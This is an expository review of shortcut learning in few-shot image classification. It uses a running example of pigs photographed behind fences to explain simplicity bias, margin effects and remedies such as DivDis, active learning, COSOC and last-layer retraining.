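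Neural networks can depend on a shortcut more completely than the two-number model does. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, and researchers have often credited it for how well large networks work on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its harms in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands.

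In Shah and colleagues' best-known test, each picture consisted of two smaller ones stacked vertically. One class combined a handwritten zero with a car, and the other combined a handwritten one with a truck. The digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles, but either half is enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard types of network on 50,000 such pictures, and all of them classified the pictures perfectly. Scrambling only the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling only the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go on, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

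The same thing happened when the simple feature was less accurate than the alternatives. In an artificial dataset, a simple feature predicted the class with 95% accuracy, while several complex features each predicted it perfectly. Small networks given only the complex features reached 100% accuracy on test data. When the simple feature was added, they used only that feature and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary test data too, which is unusual. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help because they all relied on the same feature.

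How far this applies to pigs depends on whether a fence is simpler than a pig. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. This is plausible for a fence, but measuring simplicity by counting the pieces of a decision boundary is practical only for features that a researcher has built. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets for this reason. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

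The training sets were also enormous by few-shot standards. This probably makes the finding more worrying for few-shot learning, since even 50,000 perfectly matching pictures did not make the networks use the vehicles. The training itself carries over less directly. A classifier on frozen features can't ignore a complex feature the way these networks did, because the backbone has already turned the picture into numbers. Simplicity bias then matters mainly by affecting which numbers the backbone produces.

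### Predictive power and ease of use

A learner may also rely on the fence for reasons other than simplicity, such as its size. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) examined pairs of image features that predicted the class equally well. Trained networks mostly represented one of the two, usually the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the untrained network. In some cases, networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label even when a nonlinearly related feature predicted the label better.

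Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set out to vary the two influences separately. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. In their artificial data, each example had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most 90%. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal, much as the fence number is three times the pig number in the two-number model.

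When neither feature is perfect, it can be best to rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much an ideal classifier would use it and counted only the excess as bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks trained on 3,200 examples overused the more available feature when both were equally predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they also relied on it when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal, deeper networks were more biased than shallower ones.

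Linear models, however, showed almost none, even though the two-number model is linear and depends mostly on the fence. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so no linear rule can label all the examples correctly, and the balance of mistakes determines the best weights. In that case, multiplying the fence signal by ten divides its weight by ten. The classes in the ten farm photographs don't overlap, so many rules label every photograph correctly, and the size of the numbers determines which of these rules has the maximum margin. The same is true of almost any support set, so the reassuring result for linear models does not extend to a small classifier trained on ten examples.

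Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If a is a feature's amplification (the strength of its signal) and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, divided by the spread within a class, the trained network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network would therefore favour the less reliable feature once its signal was more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class and approximates the network's behaviour, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. But the formula shows why a modest difference in signal strength might outweigh a modest difference in reliability.

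In photographs, a feature's signal strength depends partly on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. They then used pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds dropped far more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy. Similar experiments with networks pre-trained on ImageNet gave similar results, which makes the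 findings more relevant to few-shot learning.

Cropping the ten photographs closer to the pig should therefore help, even if a strip of fence stays visible. This is an extrapolation, because none of these tests used support sets of only a few pictures.

Recent theory suggests that predictivity and availability are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the mathematics of very wide networks to measure availability in a trained model instead of setting it in advance. The measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut agreed with the true label more often, so a feature may become easier for a model to use partly because it is predictive. However, if a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others, as happened on Waterbirds.

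### Shortcuts when the pig alone would be enough

The pig rule makes no mistakes, so the experiments with overlapping classes leave it unclear why training should give the fence any weight once the support set contains a conflicting example.

The two-number model with one unfenced pig is essentially a case that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed for this reason. The maximum-margin rule is (1, 0), but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. Suppose that the loss on each example is e to the power of minus its score (with the sign reversed for pictures without a pig). With nine matching examples and one unfenced pig, the average loss is

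0.9 e^−(w₁ + 3w₂) + 0.1 e^−(w₁ − 3w₂)

At first, the nine matching examples dominate and training increases the fence weight. The weight stops increasing when the unfenced pig lowers it as strongly as the other nine raise it, which happens when the fence contributes 3w₂ = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1 to the score. The pig weight continues to grow, but only logarithmically. After 1,000 units of training (the number of steps times their size), the pig contributes about 6.4. After a million units, it contributes about 13.3 and the fence still contributes 1.1, so training a thousand times longer only halves the fence's influence relative to the pig's.

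In this example, the classifier learns to classify unfenced pigs correctly fairly early, so the leftover fence weight causes errors only when the pig signal is weak, as it might be for a distant or half-hidden pig. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the decline is similarly slow in a wider class of problems, and slower for stronger correlations. To test for the effect in real networks, they made two copies of each picture in a set, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The duplicates add no new information and don't move the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the spurious feature.

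The second mechanism that Nagarajan and colleagues identify would remain even after endless training. They found that the more handwritten digits a classifier is trained on, the larger the weights it needs to separate them by shape, perhaps because larger collections contain more difficult cases. Classifying a thousand pigs by shape alone therefore takes much larger weights than classifying ten unfenced pigs by shape. The maximum-margin rule has the smallest possible weights, so it uses the fence to classify the many matching pictures and adds just enough shape to classify the few conflicting ones.

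Let r be the weight size needed to fit the conflicting examples divided by the size needed to fit all examples, using only core features in both cases. If the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin rule is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. When r is below one sixteenth, this weight exceeds one half, so reversing the spurious feature changes the answer for any example that had a score of 1.

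Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested a related mechanism with a linear classifier. Each example had a core feature that always gave the right label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as large, and 298 numbers that were noise. The classifier learned to label all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test examples in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data, whereas using the core feature alone would have given 100%.

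The classifier had handled the roughly 100 conflicting training examples by memorising their noise, as in the earlier calculation with the leaves. It got about 90% of new matching examples right, but only about 30% of new conflicting ones. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough, the conflicting examples are few enough and the noise has enough dimensions. This failure does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition other researchers had often blamed.

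Puli's and Shah's groups disagree about the cause. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias explains why networks learn a linear feature before a nonlinear one, but not why they rely on one linear feature rather than another or why later training doesn't correct this. But maximising the margin cannot explain the digit-and-vehicle networks, because a rule that used both halves of the picture would have had a wider margin than the rules they learned. The two explanations seem to apply to different situations. The margin explanation fits better for a small linear classifier on frozen features that can separate its support set perfectly. Simplicity bias may matter more in the earlier training of the backbone.

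Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss so that it favours equal scores for all examples rather than the largest possible scores. One version adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score. With one unfenced pig in the two-number model, equal scores require w₁ + 3w₂ = w₁ − 3w₂, so the fence weight, w₂, must be zero. On Waterbirds, four versions of this idea raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, they raised it from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Training took no longer than usual, though each figure averages only two runs.

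This remedy is much less promising for a support set. It does nothing when all ten pictures match, because the rule (0.1, 0.3) already scores them equally. It may not help with a counterexample either. In the calculation with private details of size 3, all ten pictures score exactly 1 in the direction of their label, yet the classifier still rejects new unfenced pigs. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores no longer determine a unique rule when there are more weights than examples, as is usual in few-shot learning.

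### Training several rules that disagree

If the labelled pictures are all matching, the learner needs information from somewhere else. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) get it from unlabelled pictures and a few well-chosen labels. Their method, DivDis, trains two or more small classifiers, called heads, on a shared backbone. Each head has to label the training pictures correctly, but the heads have to give different answers on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will be used.

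Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between the heads' answers, a measure of how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could learn the fence rule and the other its exact opposite on the unlabelled pictures, so both would depend on the fence. A further term can stop a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. In the ideal case, one head responds to pigs and the other to fences. A person then labels the few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right.

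Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with every mismatched bird removed, so the labelled data supported the bird rule and the background rule equally. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. A pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using the same extra labels to choose the better of two such networks raised this only to 36.0%. The gain therefore came from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two other methods that used 128. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, it reached over 75% when the two halves no longer matched, while the standard methods did no better than guessing.

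The labels take little effort to obtain, but the method needs unlabelled pictures in which the correlation is weaker, and each training step takes about twice the computation. It also assumes that the right pair of rules makes nearly independent predictions, which may be false. If 80% of pigs and 10% of other animals in the new pictures stand near fences, the pig rule and the fence rule share about 0.4 bits of information out of a possible 1. Minimising this shared information could then push the heads away from the two rules somebody wants to compare.

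Results on the original datasets, which include some conflicting examples, were mixed. On CelebA, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong. That comparison used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings, which requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

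Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, applied a similar idea to the tank legend. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests on dark days, and it did learn to use brightness. Their software then found a second rule that fit the same labels, and the two unlabelled pictures on which the rules disagreed most were enough to decide which rule to use. This is a company's account of its own product and gives no technical details or measure of accuracy, so it illustrates the approach but is weak evidence for it.

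### Choosing which picture to label

Active learning is a simpler way to find a counterexample. The model selects, from a pool of unlabelled pictures, those whose labels are likely to be most informative. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested a basic version called uncertainty sampling. After training on a small labelled set, the model selects the pictures for which its most probable label has the lowest probability, then trains again with these newly labelled pictures included.

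The two-number model suggests why uncertainty sampling could find the forest pig. Under the rule (0.1, 0.3), a fenced pig scores 1 because both numbers point the same way. For an unfenced pig they partly cancel, so the score is −0.8 and the model is slightly less certain. A rule that used only the fence would score the two pictures 1 and −1, with equal confidence, which gives no basis for choosing the forest pig. Uncertainty sampling can therefore detect the conflict between pig and fence only if the pig already has some influence on the score.

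With pre-trained image networks on Waterbirds, uncertainty sampling selected many more birds on mismatched backgrounds than random selection would have. Average accuracy on a test with balanced backgrounds was 11 percentage points higher than with random selection, and uncertainty sampling matched random selection's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. Most of the improvement came from the mismatched birds, on which accuracy rose by about 25 points. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as 2 points on ordinary photographs in which people tended to appear with buildings rather than trees.

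Without pre-training, uncertainty sampling was no better than random selection and sometimes worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes both the core feature and the spurious one easier to read from the network. When they tested this on Waterbirds, a linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time from pre-trained features and 31% from untrained ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference supports their explanation but is not large. Pre-training on ordinary photographs did not help with tissue samples or satellite images.

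These experiments are closer to few-shot conditions than most of the others. At least one analysis started from 40 labelled pictures and added 20. But active learning takes more of a person's time than labelling everything at once, and it works less well when the labels contain mistakes. It also needs a pool with some unfenced pigs.

Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that even the right picture often has little effect when it is simply added to the training set. One problem is dilution. Ten new pictures in a training set of 10,010 account for about 0.1% of the average loss. Dilution matters much less in a support set of ten, where a single counterexample accounts for 10%. The other problem is memorisation, which is at least as serious with few examples as with many.

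Their solution keeps the newly labelled pictures separate. If D is the existing labelled set, Q the new batch, θ the model's weights and η the size of a step, the method minimises

L_D(θ) + L_Q( θ − η∇L_D(θ) )

The second term measures the error on the new pictures after a trial step of training on the old ones. To reduce it, the model needs weights from which training on fenced pigs also improves its answers on the unfenced one. A model that has only memorised the unfenced pig may do badly, because the next step on fenced pigs can undo the memorised answer. Later batches build on the objective from earlier rounds.

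Chew and Wang report that accuracy on minority groups rose by up to 29.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and up to 24.0 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. These are the largest gains across several ways of selecting examples, so typical gains must be smaller. The method also adds computation because every update includes a trial step for each batch collected so far.

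## How pre-training supplies the background features

A few-shot learner rarely learns to detect anything new. A network can't learn what a snout or a fence post looks like from ten photographs, so few-shot training sets the weights on features that the backbone already computes. The pig and fence numbers were given in the two-number model, but in practice both come from earlier training on the base classes.

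### Why base-class training stores the background

Training on the base classes changes the backbone's weights in whatever way reduces errors on those classes. Suppose the classes include sheep, tractors and guitars. A feature that responds to fences helps distinguish sheep and tractors from guitars, so training strengthens it. The feature also improves accuracy on new pictures of these classes, because most new pictures of sheep and tractors come from farms too.

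Few-shot tasks use novel classes, which differ from the base classes seen in pre-training. *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the category gap and argues that it turns knowledge of image backgrounds from helpful to harmful. In its illustration, a backbone learns from images of birds on branches and shells on beaches, then has to tell guitars from drums. The link between branches and birds is now useless, but the backbone still responds to the surroundings, so a guitar in a misleading setting is classified as a drum.

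Background features learned in pre-training can sometimes help, because the support and query images of a novel class may share a background. Whether they help or hurt overall depends on the dataset and has to be measured.

Luo and colleagues also distinguish this problem from the one with camera traps. A trap photographs every species against the same scene, so the scene doesn't help identify the species, and training pushes the network not to use it. The difficulty at a new trap then comes from the unfamiliar background rather than a shortcut. This holds only if each trap photographs a similar mix of animals. If a trap beside a stream photographed mostly one species, the network would learn to identify that species by the stream.

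### Training and testing on cropped pictures

To measure the effect of backgrounds, Luo and colleagues used miniImageNet, a standard few-shot benchmark with 100 ImageNet classes and 600 pictures of each. They took 100 pictures from each of 27 base classes for training and 40 from each of the 20 test classes, then cropped all 3,500 by hand to a rectangle around the object.

They compared two learners with the same type of backbone. The cosine classifier's backbone learns by sorting pictures into all the base classes at once, while the prototypical network's backbone learns from small few-shot tasks made from those classes. At test time both are prototype classifiers that compare features by cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) instead of distance.

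Each backbone was trained on the original pictures, the crops, or a mixture in which every picture had a 50% chance of appearing cropped. The table gives accuracy on five-way tasks, where random guessing scores 20%.

| Learner and training pictures | Uncropped test, 1 example | Uncropped test, 5 examples | Cropped test, 1 example | Cropped test, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier, original | 45.29% | 62.73% | 49.03% | 66.75% |
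| Cosine classifier, cropped | 44.84% | 60.85% | 52.22% | 68.65% |
| Cosine classifier, mixed | 46.02% | 62.91% | 51.87% | 68.98% |
| Prototypical network, original | 40.57% | 52.74% | 44.24% | 56.75% |
| Prototypical network, cropped | 40.25% | 53.25% | 46.93% | 61.16% |
| Prototypical network, mixed | 45.25% | 59.23% | 50.72% | 64.96% |

Cropping the test pictures raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 3.7 to 7.9 percentage points. Luo and colleagues conclude that the background harms few-shot classification at test time. But some of the gain probably comes from the object's size, since every picture enters the network at the same size and a crop therefore enlarges the object. The ants in the test set fill only about a quarter of their pictures on average, so cropping makes them much bigger.

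Comparing backbones trained on different pictures gives better evidence of a shortcut. On cropped tests, backbones trained on cropped pictures beat those trained on the originals by 1.9 to 4.4 points, which is consistent with the originals having let the backbone rely on background cues. Part of this gain could come from the training and test pictures both being cropped, although Luo and colleagues point out that their ordinary training already included random crops.

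On uncropped test images, training on crops alone did slightly worse than training on the originals, except for the prototypical network with five examples, which gained half a point. A backbone trained without backgrounds doesn't learn to ignore them, because it has never had to find an object in a cluttered scene.

Luo and colleagues explain the losses this way, and note that they were largest for classes whose objects fill little of the picture. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points on malamutes, 10.3 on golden retrievers and 9.7 on dalmatians. But object size only loosely predicts the loss. Dalmatians and black-footed ferrets both fill about 51% of their pictures, yet accuracy on the ferrets fell by only 0.9 points.

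Mixed training avoided these losses. It raised the prototypical network's accuracy on uncropped pictures by 6.5 points with five examples, but hardly changed the cosine classifier's. The mixture may have helped partly because it was harder to memorise, and not only because it reduced reliance on backgrounds. The prototypical network's training error fell to zero within ten passes through either the original or the cropped pictures, but fell much more slowly with the mixture. Luo and colleagues say they do not know what shortcut the network learned from the crops.

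### Searching for the patch that a class shares

Cropping a large training set by hand is impractical, so Luo and colleagues developed a method called COSOC to find the object automatically. It looks for a patch that recurs across pictures of the same class, assuming that the object is what those pictures share.

The first stage prepares the training pictures. It needs a backbone that is good at recognising objects, and for this the researchers used contrastive learning, in which a network has to match two altered views of one picture among thousands of views of others. With five examples, a contrastive backbone scored 78.1% on uncropped tests, worse than the cosine classifier's 80.2%, but 85.1% on crops, where the cosine classifier reached 82.9%. (These backbones trained on the full set of base classes, hence the higher figures than in the table.) The procedure for each base class is then:

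1. Take 30 random crops of every picture and compute their features.
2. Group the crops of the whole class into clusters of similar features.
3. Discard any cluster that appears in fewer than half of the pictures, since it may be background.
4. Score each crop by its closeness to the nearest remaining cluster, and keep the three best crops of each picture.

Training uses a mixture of whole pictures and these crops, and prefers the crops when their scores are high.

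The second stage works on the few-shot task itself. It takes seven crops of each support picture and looks for the combination, one crop per picture, whose features are most alike. If v₁, …, v_K are the features of the chosen crops, the ideal choice maximises the total similarity over all pairs:

Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over i < j

In practice, the method approximates the solution by finding a shared feature, storing it, removing the matching crops and repeating the search until none are left. Crops of a query picture then compete for the best matches with these stored features, and each feature counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it.

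On the full benchmark, COSOC reached 69.3% with one example and 85.2% with five. For a fair comparison, the cosine classifier also averaged over seven crops, and it scored 64.4% and 82.7%. The first stage followed by hand-made crops at test time gave 72.7% and 87.4%, so the automatic search achieved much of the possible gain. Standard software for finding the most conspicuous region of a picture gave no benefit at test time. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because, in a picture of a man walking a dog, the man may be more conspicuous than the dog, but he won't be in the other pictures of dogs.

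If all five support pigs stand behind a fence, the fence is also a patch that the class shares, and the search cannot distinguish it from the object. The fence may even be the better match, since fences look more alike than pigs in different poses. For example, if any two fence crops have a similarity of 0.9 and any two pig crops 0.7, the ten pairs among the five pictures total 9 for the fence and 7 for the pig, so the method picks the fence first. If one picture instead shows a pig in a forest, and its closest crop has a similarity of 0.3 to the fences, the fence total drops to 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.6. The pig total is still 7, so the method picks the pig first.

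With these invented figures, one image of a pig without a fence is enough for the method to work, but without any such image it strengthens the shortcut it is meant to remove. The damage is limited because a later round may still select the pig, though with less weight. But a fence that runs across the whole picture will appear in several of the seven crops and could be selected in several rounds.

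Luo and colleagues do not discuss a background that every support picture shares. Their rule for discarding clusters assumes that a background appears in a minority of a class's pictures. That may be reasonable for a base class with 600 pictures from many places, but it is much less safe for five pictures, which can all come from one farm.

### Pre-trained knowledge as a confounder

A confounder influences two variables and so creates a correlation between them even though neither causes the other. In *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that pre-trained knowledge is a confounder in few-shot learning. When they fine-tuned a classifier on the support set, a stronger backbone raised average accuracy but lowered it on queries that looked unlike the support examples of their class. In one task, most of the support dogs stood on yellow grass, and the classifier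 labelled lions on yellow grass as dogs. The stronger backbone also recognised grass more reliably, which strengthened the misleading cue.

Their causal graph has four variables. D is the pre-trained knowledge, X the features of a picture, C a description of those features in terms learned during pre-training (such as "grassy"), and Y the label. The arrows are D → X, D → C, X → C, X → Y and C → Y. An ideal classifier would use only the influence of X on Y. But D affects both X and Y, because pre-trained knowledge of grass produces the grass features and, through C, connects them to the label.

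An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the features. Yue and colleagues want P(Y|do(X)), the probability if somebody could set the features by intervention, free of the influence of D. A standard result called the backdoor adjustment calculates this by dividing D into parts d:

P(Y|do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y|X = x, D = d, C = g(x, d)) P(D = d), summed over d

Here g(x, d) describes picture x in terms of one part of the knowledge. The last factor, the weight of each part, is the important one. In an ordinary prediction it would be P(D = d|X = x), so a picture with grass would give more weight to knowledge about grass. After the adjustment, each part's weight stays the same from picture to picture.

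The difficulty is dividing a network's knowledge into parts. One of the paper's solutions splits the backbone's 512 feature values into eight groups of 64, trains a classifier on each group and averages their predictions. Another treats each base class as a part and takes an average of the base classes a picture resembles, which it adds to the picture's features. A third combines these two methods and nearly always performed best.

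The combined version improved every method tested. For fine-tuned classifiers, the average gain was 3.6 points with one example and 1.2 with five. A linear classifier on miniImageNet, for instance, went from 56.3% to 60.1% with one example. The combined version also helped when backbones trained on miniImageNet classified bird species.

These gains are weak evidence for the causal account, because averaging several classifiers often raises accuracy anyway. A more direct test used heatmaps to check whether the pixels that most influenced the answer lay within a box around the object. For the linear classifier, this measure rose from 25.2% to 26.7% with one example and from 29.0% to 29.9% with five. If the adjustment had removed most of the background's influence, these increases should have been larger.

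Luo and colleagues object that the adjustment treats pre-trained knowledge as a black box and cannot identify which part of it is harmful. The objection seems right. If the two-number model had a separate classifier for each number, one would label the forest pig "pig" and the other would reject that label with equal confidence. This tie is better than the earlier rejection, but the method produces it by weighting every part equally, which would dilute a useful feature in the same way.

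Yue and colleagues also claim that learning from many examples comes close to the causal answer without any adjustment. They cite a five-way classifier that reached 95% accuracy with 550 examples per class, compared with 79% with five. This can work if the photographs show lions on grass of every colour, but it fails if the collection is biased, no matter how many photographs there are.

### Whether the backbone lacks the pig or the classifier ignores it

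A classifier might rely on the fence because its backbone never learned to represent pigs, or because the backbone did learn pig features but the classifier gives them too little weight. These two problems need very different remedies.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this with Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet on versions of the dataset that varied in how strongly bird and background were correlated. They then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

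| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half on matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a mismatched bird did worse than guessing on its worst group, but with the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without the correlation. The two-number model likewise accepts a pig once the fence signal is removed. In the last row, training on birds without backgrounds gave only 75.2% on ordinary pictures, which repeats the awkward result of Luo and colleagues.

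Kirichenko and colleagues then tested networks without pre-training on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit on top and a harder image below. When the digit always matched the class, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. The researchers then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on group-balanced examples. This classifier recognized the lower image well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a vehicle. If as few as 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation, it recognized vehicles too. A backbone therefore seems to fail to learn the core feature only when the correlation in its training data is perfect and the shortcut is far simpler.

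Replacing the final classifier in this way is called last-layer retraining. It works well on the usual benchmarks, but it needs data in which the correlation is weaker. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it had also appeared to work with unbalanced data. They first suspected that the network's features for pictures it had trained on differed from its features for new ones, but their experiments on four datasets did not support this explanation. Retraining helped greatly when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the old, but not when the balance was the same.

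Fitting a small classifier to a support set is the same operation as last-layer retraining, but a support set of five pigs with fences and five other pictures without them has the worst possible balance. The backbone's pig features are of little use if the only labelled examples give the classifier no reason to prefer them to fence features. Even a balanced set is not always enough. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which also examined medical data, found that retraining could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

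A method from 2026 keeps the backbone frozen and changes the support features instead. In *HSFM*, short for hard-set-guided feature-space meta-learning, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) start with the features of a small set of training pictures. They also pick a "hard set", the validation pictures of each class on which the current classifier has the highest loss. The method trains the classifier for a few steps on the support features, measures its loss on the hard set, and works out how a small change to each support feature would have reduced that loss. If H stands for the support features, W′ and b′ for the classifier after those steps, and η for the step size, the update is

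H ← H − η ∇_H L_hard( W′(H), b′(H) )

In the pig example, a hard set with some unfenced pigs would push the features of the fenced pigs towards "pig without a fence". Yazdan Parast and colleagues saw something like this when they used an image generator to turn the edited features back into pictures, and waterbirds on water became waterbirds on land.

With a standard backbone, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 30.6% to 89.2% on CelebA. Last-layer retraining on balanced data reached 92.3% and 88.3%. The Waterbirds run resembles few-shot learning in using only 16 support pictures per class, but its backbone had first trained on the whole dataset, and the hard set came from 1,199 labelled validation pictures, half of them with mismatched backgrounds. In another test, the classifier was trained on pictures of cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes,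 then had to recognise both animals on shelves. All 81 validation pictures showed shelves.

The method uses counterexamples well, but it requires them. It also depends on a backbone with informative enough features, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge.

How the classifier uses the features also matters. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for shortcuts in few-shot sound classification, swapped classifiers between separately trained backbones. In one type of backbone, the length of the feature vector often carried information about background sound. Normalising the vector, which keeps its direction and discards its length, removed that cue and improved accuracy significantly. Normalising would not help with a fence that changes the vector's direction. Some swaps severely damaged performance when the new classifier was designed for features of a different form.

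### Richer features and stronger backbones

If the features of the pig can vanish during pre-training, one response is to make the backbone keep more of them. Zhang (2025), in *AI for the Open-World*, a doctoral thesis, explains why ordinary training doesn't. Let C(Φ) be the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach on the training data with a set of features Φ. Adding a feature φ can never raise this loss, but if

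C(Φ ∪ {φ}) = C(Φ)

the feature is redundant, and training has no reason to keep it. The equation depends on the data. Suppose that hooves and fences are enough to identify every farm animal among the base classes. A snout detector is then redundant, and only becomes valuable when somebody asks for pigs.

Weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a network's weights small, can improve accuracy on the training task while making the learned features less useful for another task. In Zhang's experiment, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when a linear classifier used the features learned on CIFAR-10 to sort the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%.

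Zhang's remedy is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting point and join their features into one list. Joining ten networks raised accuracy on ImageNet, their training task, from 75.6% to 78.4%, and on a collection of 8,000 other classes from 37.9% to 49.7%. Extra size alone doesn't explain the gain on the new classes, because four networks trained separately and then joined reached 46.6% there, compared with 41.9% for the same four trained as a single network.

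Joined features also did well on few-shot tasks with one or five examples. Joining the features of five checkpoints from a single training run worked nearly as well as joining those of five separate networks, so the network had apparently learned useful features and later lost them.

None of these tests distinguishes objects from backgrounds. A backbone with more features may detect snouts that another misses, but it will also detect more kinds of fence, mud and sky. It will also have more features that separate ten photographs by chance.

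The diversity of the pre-training data may matter more than the number of features. *Facts in Stats* (2025) studied language models that had to recall facts from text with varying templates. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each model. Features from low-diversity pre-training remained poor even when the last layer learned from diverse text. With features from high-diversity pre-training, the last layer could reach perfect accuracy after learning only from low-diversity text, apparently because those features already separated the fact from the template. Performance fell when the researchers also trained the rest of the network on the low-diversity text.

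By analogy, a backbone trained on images of many animals with and without fences might perform better with a biased support set, and fine-tuning the whole backbone on that set might undo the advantage. The analogy is not close, because the low-diversity text still varied somewhat, while in the ten photographs neither the pig nor the fence ever appears without the other. The two-number model also failed despite having clean, separate numbers.

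According to several recent papers, the backbone matters more than the method built on top of it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) endorses the view that the feature extractor's design and training data influence worst-group accuracy the most. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for ordinary few-shot accuracy. Its simple classifiers on a frozen backbone beat all earlier published results on a standard set of 11 datasets by 4.6 to 11.0 points, and it attributes most of that margin to the stronger backbone. When the methods used identical features, their results differed little.

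Using the same backbone better can still improve accuracy somewhat. *LE-GDA* (2026) combines features from several layers instead of using only the last, which raised accuracy by a median of 0.8 points with 16 examples per class. Combining several versions of the last layer gave a median gain of zero, so the useful information must have come from the earlier layers. It is still unclear what kind of information this was. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) found that a better classifier on frozen features could be competitive with methods that adjust part of the backbone, with much less computation, even when the new pictures came from a different field.

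These are averages over test pictures that mostly resemble the support pictures. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) criticises a widely used set of 11 datasets, apparently the same one, because most of its pictures come from modern cities and resemble parts of ImageNet. The tasks are easy even with a few examples. A stronger backbone can therefore raise the score without showing whether it made the classifier better at finding the pig or the fence.

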